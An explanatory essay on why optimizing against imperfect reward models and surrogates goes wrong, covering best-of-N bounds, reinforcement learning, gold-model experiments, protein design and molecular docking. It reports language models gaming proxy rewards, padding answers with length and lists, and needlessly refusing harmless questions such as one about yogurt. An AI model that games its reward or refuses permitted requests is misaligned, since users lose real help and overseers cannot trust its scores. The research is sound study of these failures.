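Best-of-N controls both the search for good outputs and the exposure to bad ones with a single number. For rewards between 0 and 1, and N large enough relative to C, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by a constant times

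C log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²).

The left-hand term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The right-hand term rises because the density ratio can be as high as N, which gives the reward model's errors more weight.

If we ignore the constants and the logarithm, and set the coverage C to 4 and ε to 0.01, the sum is 0.29 with 16 candidates, 0.14 with 86 and 0.32 with 1,000. It is smallest when the number of candidates N is (2C/ε)^(2/3), which is about 86. With 16 candidates, most of the bound comes from missing good outputs, and with 1,000, nearly all of it comes from the reward model's errors.

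Huang and colleagues also proved that the rising term is real by showing that, for each N, there is a case in which the regret of best-of-N is at least proportional to √(N × ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, until it reaches the limit of the reward scale. One of their constructions has just three possible outputs: a worthless one, the best one and an overrated one that the reward model scores highest. The starting model produces the overrated output with probability 1/(2N), so it is among N candidates at least 39% of the time. For 1,000 candidates and a mean-square error of 0.001, the overrated output is also worthless and has a probability of 1 in 2,000, which makes it the same flaw as in the table at half the frequency.

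Even with the best choice of N, the regret of best-of-N can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best methods achieve regret proportional to ε. Making ε a thousand times smaller would then reduce the regret of best-of-N only a hundredfold.

To find the best N, developers need to know both C and ε, and they usually know neither. As Tang and colleagues pointed out, held-out comparisons don't determine the mean-square error. The coverage depends on how often the starting model answers a particular prompt well. In the simplified formula, the minimum is at 86 candidates for a prompt with a coverage of 4 and at 400 for a prompt with a coverage of 40, so a single N can be too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. Huang and colleagues note that the safe limit may be impossible to know, especially for individual prompts.

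Testing a small N first can miss the problem. A developer who checks 50 answers, each chosen from 16 candidates, has a 45% chance of seeing no worthless output from the 1-in-1,000 flaw, although the same flaw would spoil most answers chosen from 1,000 candidates. The flaw can't be detected from the scores either, because the highest score in a batch never falls as the batch grows.

### Best-of-N on school mathematics

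Huang and colleagues measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers. For each of about a thousand problems, a language model wrote about 20,000 solutions. They then repeatedly drew batches of up to N = 8,192 solutions and used a reward model to select one from each batch. They counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right.

With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, accuracy first rose above that of a single answer, then fell as N grew, while the scores of the selected answers kept rising. The table gives the change in accuracy at 8,192 candidates as a percentage of single-answer accuracy.

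| Model writing the answers | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

All four language models did worse with OASST than if they had written only one answer. All four did better with ARMO-RM, the largest reward model, although the amplification factor was about 64 in every case. At that factor, a bound below 10% would require a past root-mean-square error below 0.16%. The bound depends on the past error but not on where in the ranking the mistakes are.

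In one representative problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a right solution, so a large enough batch would always produce a right answer. On any problem, very large batches nearly always return the highest-scoring solution. Accuracy then depends only on how often that solution is right, and the reward model's performance on ordinary solutions no longer matters.

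Mathematics problems also suit best-of-N because an answer is either right or wrong. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, 16 attempts include at least one right answer 99% of the time. Beyond that, more attempts mostly add chances for a wrong answer to score highest. Huang and colleagues proved that, for tasks like this, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to their standard.

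### Counting wins instead of rewards

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object that average true reward is often the wrong measure. Developers usually have only comparisons between answers, so the size of a reward may mean little. They propose instead the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a fresh answer from the starting model, counting ties as half.

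Missing an exceptional output lowers the win rate only slightly. An answer from the top 1% wins 99.5% of its comparisons on average, and one from the top 0.01% wins 99.995%, however much better it is. Huang and colleagues' lower bounds use rare outputs with extreme rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for the win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

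Their error measure, the share of pairs of ordinary answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order, is also closer to what developers can test. But their regret bound still contains this share multiplied by N. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the reward model misorders a pair whenever exactly one of the two answers is worthless, which happens in 0.2% of pairs. The product is therefore 20% for 100 candidates and 200% for 1,000. For a reward model that misorders 10% of pairs, it reaches 100% with 10 candidates.

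Measuring by win rate therefore weakens the case against best-of-N, but overestimates are still a danger. With 1,000 candidates, the system would still return a worthless answer 63% of the time, and such an answer loses nearly every comparison. The win rate is better suited to choosing between pleasant replies than to searching for one exceptional idea.

### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

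Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, but in an idealised form it also amounts to reweighting the starting model's outputs. Developers usually maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The exact solution is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where p and q are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and r is its score. The number β is called the temperature. A lower β means a weaker penalty, so training favours high scores more strongly. Real training only approximates this solution.

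The exponential makes the result very sensitive to β. Suppose the same flaw gives worthless outputs a score of 1, while every other output correctly scores 0.5. At a temperature of 0.2, the worthless share rises from 0.1% to 1.2%. At 0.1 it is 13%, and at 0.05 it is 96%. The KL divergence at a temperature of 0.1 is only about 0.5 nats, which would give a developer monitoring it little cause for concern.

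The earlier example of a normal distribution shifted by 3 is also a case of this reweighting. If scores have a standard normal distribution under P, a temperature of 1/3 moves their mean to 3 and leaves the variance at 1, giving an amplification factor of 90. Best-of-1,000 reaches a higher average score, 3.2, with a factor of only 22, because its density ratio can't exceed 1,000, while the density ratio for exponential reweighting is unbounded.

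A reward model for this kind of training should therefore be accurate on the outputs that the reweighting favours. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, a mathematical study of a two-layer network. The inputs are normally distributed, and the true reward depends on them through a single hidden direction that the network must learn. A small error on the starting distribution doesn't guarantee a good policy, because exponential weighting can magnify modest errors where rewards are high.

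The paper's ideal error measure weights each squared error by exp(r*/β), where r* is the true reward. Because r* is not known in advance, the paper analyses training with weights based on the noisy reward labels or on the scores of an earlier, fixed reward model. It also allows for adding the same constant to every score, since this leaves the optimized policy unchanged.

Weighting by true reward can hide outputs that the proxy overrates, as the 1-in-1,000 flaw shows. The root-mean-square error is 3.2% on ordinary outputs. At a temperature of 0.1, it falls to 0.26% when outputs are weighted by true reward, because the worthless ones get very little weight. Weighting by the proxy's own scores instead raises it to 36%. True-reward weighting helps developers find excellent outputs that the proxy underrates, but to find overrated ones, they need to test where the proxy's scores are high.

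Higuchi and colleagues' bound accounts for this difference. It multiplies the weighted error by a factor that depends on how well the weighted data represent the distributions between the ideal policy and the learned one. In this example, the learned policy produces worthless outputs about 19,000 times as often as the ideal one, so the factor is large and the small weighted error guarantees little. The error terms in their bounds also grow as the temperature falls. A lower temperature can bring the policy closer to the best outputs, but only if the reward model is accurate enough there. When the weights come from an earlier reward model, its mistakes add to the error, so fewer temperatures are safe.

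Aminian and colleagues use an error measure that gives extra weight to large errors wherever they occur:

(1/t) × log E_P[exp(t × (r − r*)²)].

When t is near 0, this quantity is close to the mean-square error, and as t grows it approaches the largest squared error on any possible output. For the 1-in-1,000 flaw, it rises from 0.001 near t = 0 to 0.03 at t = 5 and 0.31 at t = 10. But developers who estimate it from 3,000 past cases have a 5% chance of drawing none of the worthless outputs, in which case their estimate is 0 for every t.

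## What happens when reward models are optimized?

To test whether optimizing a reward model helps or harms, experimenters need a measure of the true objective that they can apply to thousands of outputs. They can use answer keys for school mathematics and scores for video games. For ordinary chatbot answers, most experimenters use a larger reward model or another language model as the judge, so the reliability of their results depends on that judge's accuracy.

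Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 2018 experiment on Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's return according to the frozen model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. The researchers had picked the reward model from their best run, so bad luck in training it doesn't explain the failure. The experiment showed that an agent can exploit a frozen reward model, but not how much optimization that takes.

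### Measuring the decline with a gold model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized against a proxy reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model and defined its score as the truth. This 6-billion-parameter model, which came from an earlier project on human preferences, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

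The gold score first rose and then fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 19 candidates (2 nats), it would take about 8,100 candidates (8 nats) to lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

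This decline is much slower than the theory's worst case. Between 1,000 and 60,000 candidates, the term that lowers the gold score, β times the KL divergence, grows by a factor of 1.7, while the amplification factor grows from 22 to 173. The proxies' errors evidently weren't concentrated at the very top of the ranking.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons also did better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

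Gao and colleagues suspect that most of the decline comes from extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy breaks down on unusual inputs. If the errors had been only independent normal noise, the gold score would have kept rising, so they must have had some other form. They could still have been rare, large errors on answers that the starting model sometimes writes, like the 1-in-1,000 flaw in the previous section. We can't tell from the curves alone which explanation is right.

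### Is a gold model a fair judge?

A gold model is also a proxy for what people want, so one could object that these experiments only show one network diverging from another. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Labellers may choose a result that only looks right. In one case, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

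However, an artificial judge has an advantage for studying covariate shift. The gold model gives an answer the same score however often that answer occurs, so the relation between input and true value stays fixed. The labels in this experiment also had no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. When the gold score falls, it is therefore because the optimizer made the proxy's existing errors more common, not because raters changed their minds or tired of a style.

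The numbers may not hold for human judgement. Networks from the same family probably share some blind spots, and an answer that exploits one of these gets a high score from both the proxy and the gold model. Real quality could then start to fall before the gold score does.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same test result

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models that do equally well on held-out human preference comparisons also agree after optimization. They pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained each copy on the preference data five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant.

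The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, and 57% if they came from the same run. With 64 summaries, the figures were 26% and 43%.

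This is an example of underspecification, in which a training procedure reliably produces models that do well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. The term comes from earlier work led by Alexander D'Amour, who also co-wrote this study. Underspecification produces real models with the same problem as the two imaginary worlds in the argument about 1,000-word answers. All 25 reward models fit the labels about equally well, and the random seed determines how each one scores unfamiliar answers.

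Two reward models may pick different summaries that are equally good, so some of the disagreement is harmless and the scores are more informative. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave was 2.2 points higher than for a single summary. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave an average rise of 1.7 points, or 76% as much. The share is also 76% for the best of 2 summaries. Independent normal noise would produce a constant share like this, so best-of-64 shows the ordinary optimizer's curse and no sign yet of a collapse on unfamiliar inputs.

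Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the training with weaker and weaker KL penalties and scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. The table shows the average score from this larger model on the assistant task.

| Size of reward model | Held-out accuracy | Penalty 0.3 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
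| 220 million | 66.7% | 0.64 | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| 770 million | 68.5% | 0.66 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| 3 billion | 69.2% | 0.76 | 1.59 | 2.02 | 2.32 |

Held-out accuracy ranks the three reward model sizes correctly, but it doesn't predict how much their results will differ. The smallest and largest models, whose accuracies differ by only 2.5 percentage points, led to almost the same result under the strongest penalty but to results 2.7 points apart under the weakest.

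Eisenstein and colleagues trained their evaluator, a kind of gold model, on the same preference data as the models it judged. To check it, they used a language model that hadn't seen those data to compare answers from before and after training. These comparisons showed more reward hacking, and the trained model's win rate fell as it moved further from its starting point. An evaluator trained on the same labels as the proxy can therefore make optimization look safer than it is.

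They also tried averaging the scores of five reward models. With the smallest model size and the weakest penalty, averaging models from different pretraining runs raised the evaluator's score from −0.35 to 1.22. Averaging didn't help where all five models made the same mistake. For example, about 8% of assistant answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training with the average, and also with three of the five models individually.

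### Improvement before any decline

Optimizing a reward model usually makes a language model better at first. In every row of the table, weakening the penalty from 0.3 to 0.1 at least doubled the evaluator's score. With the largest reward model, the score was still improving at a penalty of 0.025 and fell only slightly, to 2.25, at 0.01. Many developers train for only a few passes through their prompts, and those who stop early may never see a decline.

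But early success is weak evidence about further optimization. The best penalty in the table was 0.1 for the smallest reward model, 0.05 for the middle one and 0.025 for the largest. A developer who found that 0.1 worked well for all three might reasonably try 0.025 next, which would be the best choice for the largest model but would work very badly for another. Gao and colleagues found some weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss are equally robust under best-of-1,000, whatever their size and training data. If so, held-out loss could help predict the peak, but only after someone has measured where the peak falls for similar proxies.

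### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself. If optimizing the proxy raises the gold score by 1.5 points and optimizing the gold model raises it by 2, the ratio is 0.75.

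The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy on RewardBench's comparisons was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for correlations of that size. They also observed that proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies, which is more important for anyone choosing a reward model. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

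If the proxy's errors were independent normal noise, its accuracy would determine how much of any rise in its score is real. At 75% accuracy, half of the rise would be real, and at 90%, about nine-tenths. Some of the measured results were outliers from this relationship. With one of the ten models as gold, the gold score hardly fell as the number of candidates grew, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracies. Results from a single gold model, as in the 2022 experiments, may therefore not be representative of how soon the gold score starts to fall.

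How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on which answers were compared. For best-of-N, it predicted best when the better answer in each pair came from the middle of the gold model's ranking and the worse one from lower down. For reinforcement learning, which optimizes further, it predicted best when the better answer came from near the top.

### Accuracy on other models' answers

Research since 2025 has examined what the usual accuracy figure omits. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks test reward models on answers from various sources, whereas training applies them only to answers from the language model being trained. To see how much this matters, they built five reward models for the language model Pythia-2.8B. All five learned from the same gold model's labels, but they differed in the share of training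 prompts paired with Pythia's own answers. The remaining prompts were paired with answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set.

| Share of prompts with Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Variance of scores on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
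| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |

The reward model that was most accurate on UltraFeedback answers was the least accurate on Pythia's, where its accuracy was 17.5 points lower, at 58.7%. The change of distribution explains only part of that gap. Even the reward model trained entirely on Pythia's answers ordered only 66.0% of them correctly, presumably because two answers from the same model are often close in quality. The difference between the two models' accuracy on Pythia's answers, about 7 points, is a fairer estimate of the loss due to the mismatch. This loss was present before any optimization, since the measurements used Pythia's answers at the start of training.

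Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia against each reward model. The reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback answers but low accuracy on Pythia's answers were ineffective for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who built test sets from the answers of the model they were optimizing and found no consistent benefit. The correlation between accuracy and outcome fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. The difference may come from how the two groups made their reward models. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse on all kinds of answers, which shows up on almost any test set. If the training answers come from a different source, the reward model gets worse on some answers and better on others, so the choice of test set can reverse the ranking.

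### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives good answers 0.51 and bad ones 0.50 is perfectly accurate, but it provides only a weak training signal. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, so when the scores of likely answers are nearly equal, the language model hardly changes.

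Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the scores' variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The result applies to both the proxy score and the gold score. They tested it by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. The compressed version was still 100% accurate, but training on it raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself, but with longer training the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

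After one pass, the rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. These figures cover only about half a dozen reward models, including the squeezed one, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful in general.

The same reward model can separate one language model's answers well and another's badly. In another experiment, with four public reward models that scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, the reward model that worked best depended on the language model. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the largest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in the scores it assigned, but because it was inaccurate, it didn't produce the largest rise in the gold score.

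Unlike covariate shift, slow learning delays improvement without making the proxy's scores less trustworthy. It doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. However, it can make a benchmark misleading about a reward model even when the benchmark's accuracy figure is correct for the answers in question.

### Moving to another preference data set

A simpler way to test how well a reward model generalizes is to apply it to preferences that someone else collected. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for "weak-to-strong" reward models, which are trained on labels from a smaller model that was itself trained on human labels. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, and it counts as a success if the larger model is more accurate than the smaller one.

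The experiments used three data sets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training on one and testing on the others in the same category. Good results on the training data set were a poor guide to results on the others. One 8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.5 percentage points on held-out comparisons from the same data, but by only 0.5 points on another set. A different training method did very well on the data set it was trained on, but its transfer gain was negative, at −0.4 points.

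Testing a model on the data set it was trained on can also underestimate how well it does on others. In one method, the larger "teacher" model writes out principles for judging answers. A model trained this way on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness data set, was 15.7 points less accurate than its teacher on HelpSteer3 but 10.0 and 6.3 points more accurate on the other two data sets. A developer who relied on the HelpSteer3 result would have rejected the model.

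Le and colleagues suggest that training on weak labels pulls a model's internal representations towards features of one data set. They add a penalty that keeps those representations close to the original ones, which gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one model trained this way on HelpSteer3 still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

The study measures only accuracy and doesn't optimize a language model against any of the reward models. The data sets also differ in how people labelled them, so some of the loss in accuracy may reflect different standards for the same answer, which would be concept shift rather than covariate shift.

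### Failures that past data would have revealed

Some proxies fail under optimization because they were bad from the start. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written reward that gave points for citations, legal jargon and length, but none for correct answers. The average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%.

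Before training, 90% of the model's responses ended with the required "yes" or "no", but afterwards only 11% did. The main reason seems to be length, because the instructions asked for the answer at the end, responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward favoured more words than would fit. The average response had 250 tokens by the second half of training, so the limit may have cut the answer off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, and they ran the training only once.

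Another measure, the "true reward", was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed near zero throughout training, even as accuracy collapsed. On the test questions, the average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because guessing and not answering earn almost the same average score. Anyone who watched only this measure would have concluded that the training did little harm.

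The experiment is a vivid example of reward hacking but weak evidence about validated proxies. On 84 questions held out from training, a similar score that depended almost entirely on length was already slightly lower for right answers than for wrong ones, because longer responses were a little less likely to be right. An ordinary test on past data would probably have shown that the reward had no useful relation to accuracy.

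In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, training on Reddit summaries doubled the length of the output. Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, so a developer could have foreseen that length might become a problem, but not how much longer the summaries would get. A developer could not have foreseen the lists in the assistant's answers from the preference data, because lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers.

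### Refusing to discuss yogurt

A reward model can also fail because the prompts have changed. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained language models on adjustable mixtures of objectives such as harmlessness and helpfulness, with a separate reward model for each objective. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the models refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness reward model, not used in training, penalised them.

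A likely explanation is that the harmlessness labels came mostly from conversations in which someone asked for something dangerous. Refusing such requests is usually right, so a reward model can predict the labels well by favouring refusals, and a held-out test on similar conversations won't reveal this bias.

Arguably, the reward model scored needless refusals correctly, since they are unhelpful but hurt nobody, and the fault would then lie in the choice of objective. The second reward model's low scores are evidence against this, but that model is also a proxy, and Lee and colleagues don't report how often the needless refusals occurred. They found no such problem on BeaverTails, a data set of harmful prompts where refusing is the correct response.

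## What happens when a search is meant to leave the known data?

Chatbot developers usually want better answers of a familiar kind, so they can use a penalty to keep the optimizer close to the data they have. A protein engineer who wants an enzyme that survives more heat than any known enzyme can't do that, because she needs one unlike those already measured.

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, explain that a search for property values nobody has observed must consider proteins far from the training data, where a learned model is least trustworthy. Engineers who trust the model too far from the data will probably design useless proteins, but they will find nothing new if they stay close to it.

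A protein can be new in three ways. Its amino acid sequence may be new while its structure and function stay familiar, which is enough for a company that wants to avoid a patent. Its structure may be new, as when engineers build a scaffold to hold a working part in place. Or it may have a new property value, such as a brightness that no known protein reaches, which also requires a new sequence and probably a new structure.

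Novelty comes in degrees. A melting point one degree above the record is a small step beyond the known data, while a protein that catalyses a reaction unlike any that known proteins catalyse would be what Fannjiang and Listgarten call "radical novelty". They think machine-learning methods may already be close to reliable for goals that are not radically new.

Even a cautious search can leave the data quickly. One simple method starts from a known protein, adds the single mutation with the best predicted result, and repeats. For a protein of 200 amino acids, the first step chooses among 3,800 single mutants (19 alternatives at each position). If a laboratory has measured only proteins with one or two mutations, the first two steps stay within the support of the past data. By the tenth step, the model is ranking proteins with up to ten mutations, far more than in any protein the laboratory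 has measured.

### Novelty search and quality-diversity search

The engineer's search leaves the known data because her goal lies outside it. Other algorithms reward leaving it for its own sake. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011, scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier finds, typically by its average distance to the nearest few. It ignores the objective, which helps when the objective is misleading. For example, if a robot in a maze scores points for ending up near the exit, a search for high scores may keep returning to a dead end just beside the exit, while a search for new end points will eventually try the way around.

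Quality-diversity search combines the two aims by looking for a collection of candidates that are good but different from each other. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) describes the popular algorithm MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive divided into cells. In a search for car designs, each cell might stand for a range of lengths and weights. The algorithm alters designs from the archive and tests the results. A new design enters its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring design. When tests are noisy, a "lucky" design can keep its cell when better ones are tested, so the optimizer's curse can arise in every cell.

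### A drift with no fixed limit

Unlike best-of-N, novelty search puts no fixed limit on the density ratio, because each round starts from the previous round's finds and rewards distance from them. If each round only selected the best of 16 candidates drawn from those finds, the largest density ratio could reach 16 after one round, 256 after two and about a trillion after ten. Novelty search also alters its finds, so it can leave the support of P.

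In the normal example, suppose that each round moves the mean outward by one standard deviation and leaves the variance at 1. After t rounds the shift is t, so

amplification factor = √exp(t²) = exp(t²/2).

The factor is 90 after three rounds of this drift, about 3,000 after four and about 270,000 after five. Best-of-N would need roughly 140 billion candidates to reach the five-round factor. To keep the bound on the new error below 10% after five rounds, the past error rate must be below about 1 in 7 trillion, which no practical test could establish.

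Real searches don't drift this regularly, and the drift stops if the possible behaviours run out. But in this example, the amplification factor from one round to the next is only 1.65, so a test on the latest finds is a much better guide to the next round than a test on the original data.

### Surrogates that fill an archive with mistakes

Quality-diversity search needs many tests, which may be slow, so researchers often use a surrogate, a learned model that predicts the test results. *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity* (2018) explains one such method, surrogate-assisted illumination, which scores candidates higher where the surrogate is uncertain. This deliberately sends the search where the surrogate has little data, but the method then runs the real test on some of the candidates it finds and adds the results to the surrogate's data.

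*Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) reports how such a surrogate performed in a search for mazes and Super Mario levels that make a game-playing agent behave in many different ways. The maze archive had 41,472 cells, defined by the number of wall squares and the average length of the agent's path. Simulating the agent in one maze took 3.5 seconds on average, while the surrogate made about 1.5 million predictions in around 90 seconds. Running that many simulations one after another would take two months.

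After a full run of the method, Bhatt and colleagues used the surrogate to fill one more archive, then simulated the agent in every maze and level in it. Only 0.06% of the mazes and 2.0% of the Mario levels belonged in their predicted cells. On average, a maze was 54 steps from its predicted cell, counting along both axes. The predictions were still informative, since two cells chosen at random from the whole grid would be about 139 steps apart.

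The search itself makes such errors more common, because it rewards filling empty cells and a wrong prediction can fill one as easily as a right one. Only 47% of the mazes ended up in a cell of their own, so much of the variety in the surrogate's archive was not real.

The method worked anyway, because only simulated mazes entered the final archive. With the same number of simulations, it filled about 16,400 cells, compared with 10,500 for MAP-Elites without a surrogate. In each round, the method simulated a small, evenly spread sample of the mazes found using the surrogate, then retrained the surrogate on the results. This allowed about 220 rounds of retraining, compared with six or seven when it simulated every maze found.

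A surrogate without frequent correction could be worse than none. In the Mario experiment, a basic version that tested every find and also lacked another of the method's improvements did significantly worse than ordinary quality-diversity search. To check whether the basic surrogate just needed more training, Bhatt and colleagues gave it as many total training passes as the version with frequent correction. The extra training produced about a third of the improvement that frequent correction gave in the mazes, and about a quarter in Mario. Most of the benefit therefore came from testing the surrogate's mistakes and learning from them.

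*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes the same pattern in tests of robots. At first the untrained surrogate fills its archive with inaccurate predictions, and true tests gradually correct it. Emptying the surrogate's archive after each round was important to the method.

### Designed proteins in the laboratory

Protein engineers can't correct a model 220 times if every correction needs laboratory work. Lee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, did most of their search on a computer. They looked for proteins that bind to GM2A, a protein implicated in a rare inherited disease. No one had reported a designed binder for GM2A. A language-model agent wrote descriptions of possible binders, and a system called Prompteina turned them into structures. The proxy was a computed confidence score for the contact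 between GM2A and the possible binder, and the agent used these scores to revise its descriptions.

The team chose 90 of its 1,000 designs for laboratory testing, and the laboratory was able to test 89. Nine bound to GM2A. Six of those nine, or 6.7% of the designs tested, bound at concentrations below one micromolar, a common threshold for a useful binder. The best had a binding constant of about 107 nanomolar.

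An earlier campaign tested 30 designs against GM2A and found no binder, which is only weak evidence that Prompteina is better. If 6.7% of designs bind well, a batch of 30 will contain no good binder about one time in eight. The team also compared Prompteina with other systems on 20 proteins, but only by computed confidence. They measured binding, the true objective, only for GM2A.

About nine in ten of the designs selected for testing failed to bind, but the campaign succeeded because an engineer needs only a few good designs and can discard the rest after the assay. A chatbot that uses best-of-N sends its selected answer to the user without a comparable test, so the same failure rate would make it useless.

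### Larger libraries of molecules

Drug researchers can now search far more molecules than any laboratory could test. In docking, a program places a virtual molecule in a protein's pocket and calculates how well it fits. Suppliers offer billions of made-to-order molecules, so researchers can dock them all and buy only the few they want to test.

Larger searches have generally given better results. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports a search of 1.7 billion molecules for inhibitors of β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. The researchers tested 1,521 new molecules and compared the results with an earlier search of 99 million, from which they had tested 44. The larger search had twice the hit rate and yielded more potent inhibitors. It also yielded 50 times as many inhibitors, though mostly because the researchers tested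 35 times as many molecules.

*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar result from comparing a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million, though its laboratory tests covered only 34 molecules from the smaller library. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites several other large screens with results in the same direction.

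A larger library can, however, make the very top of the ranking much worse. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, examined the best-scoring molecules from a search of 1.3 billion against the σ₂ receptor. Over 98% of the top 100 were artefacts because the program had scored the wrong tautomer, a version of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. Such artefacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

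Their explanation resembles the 1-in-1,000 flaw in best-of-N. Suppose that 0.001% of molecules are artefacts that outscore everything else. A library of a million contains 10 of them, which make up 10% of the top 100. A library of 10 million contains 100, enough to fill the list, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. The density ratio bound is exact for the library of a million. Each molecule in the top 100 has 10,000 times the share of that list that it had of the library, and 10,000 × 0.001% is 10%.

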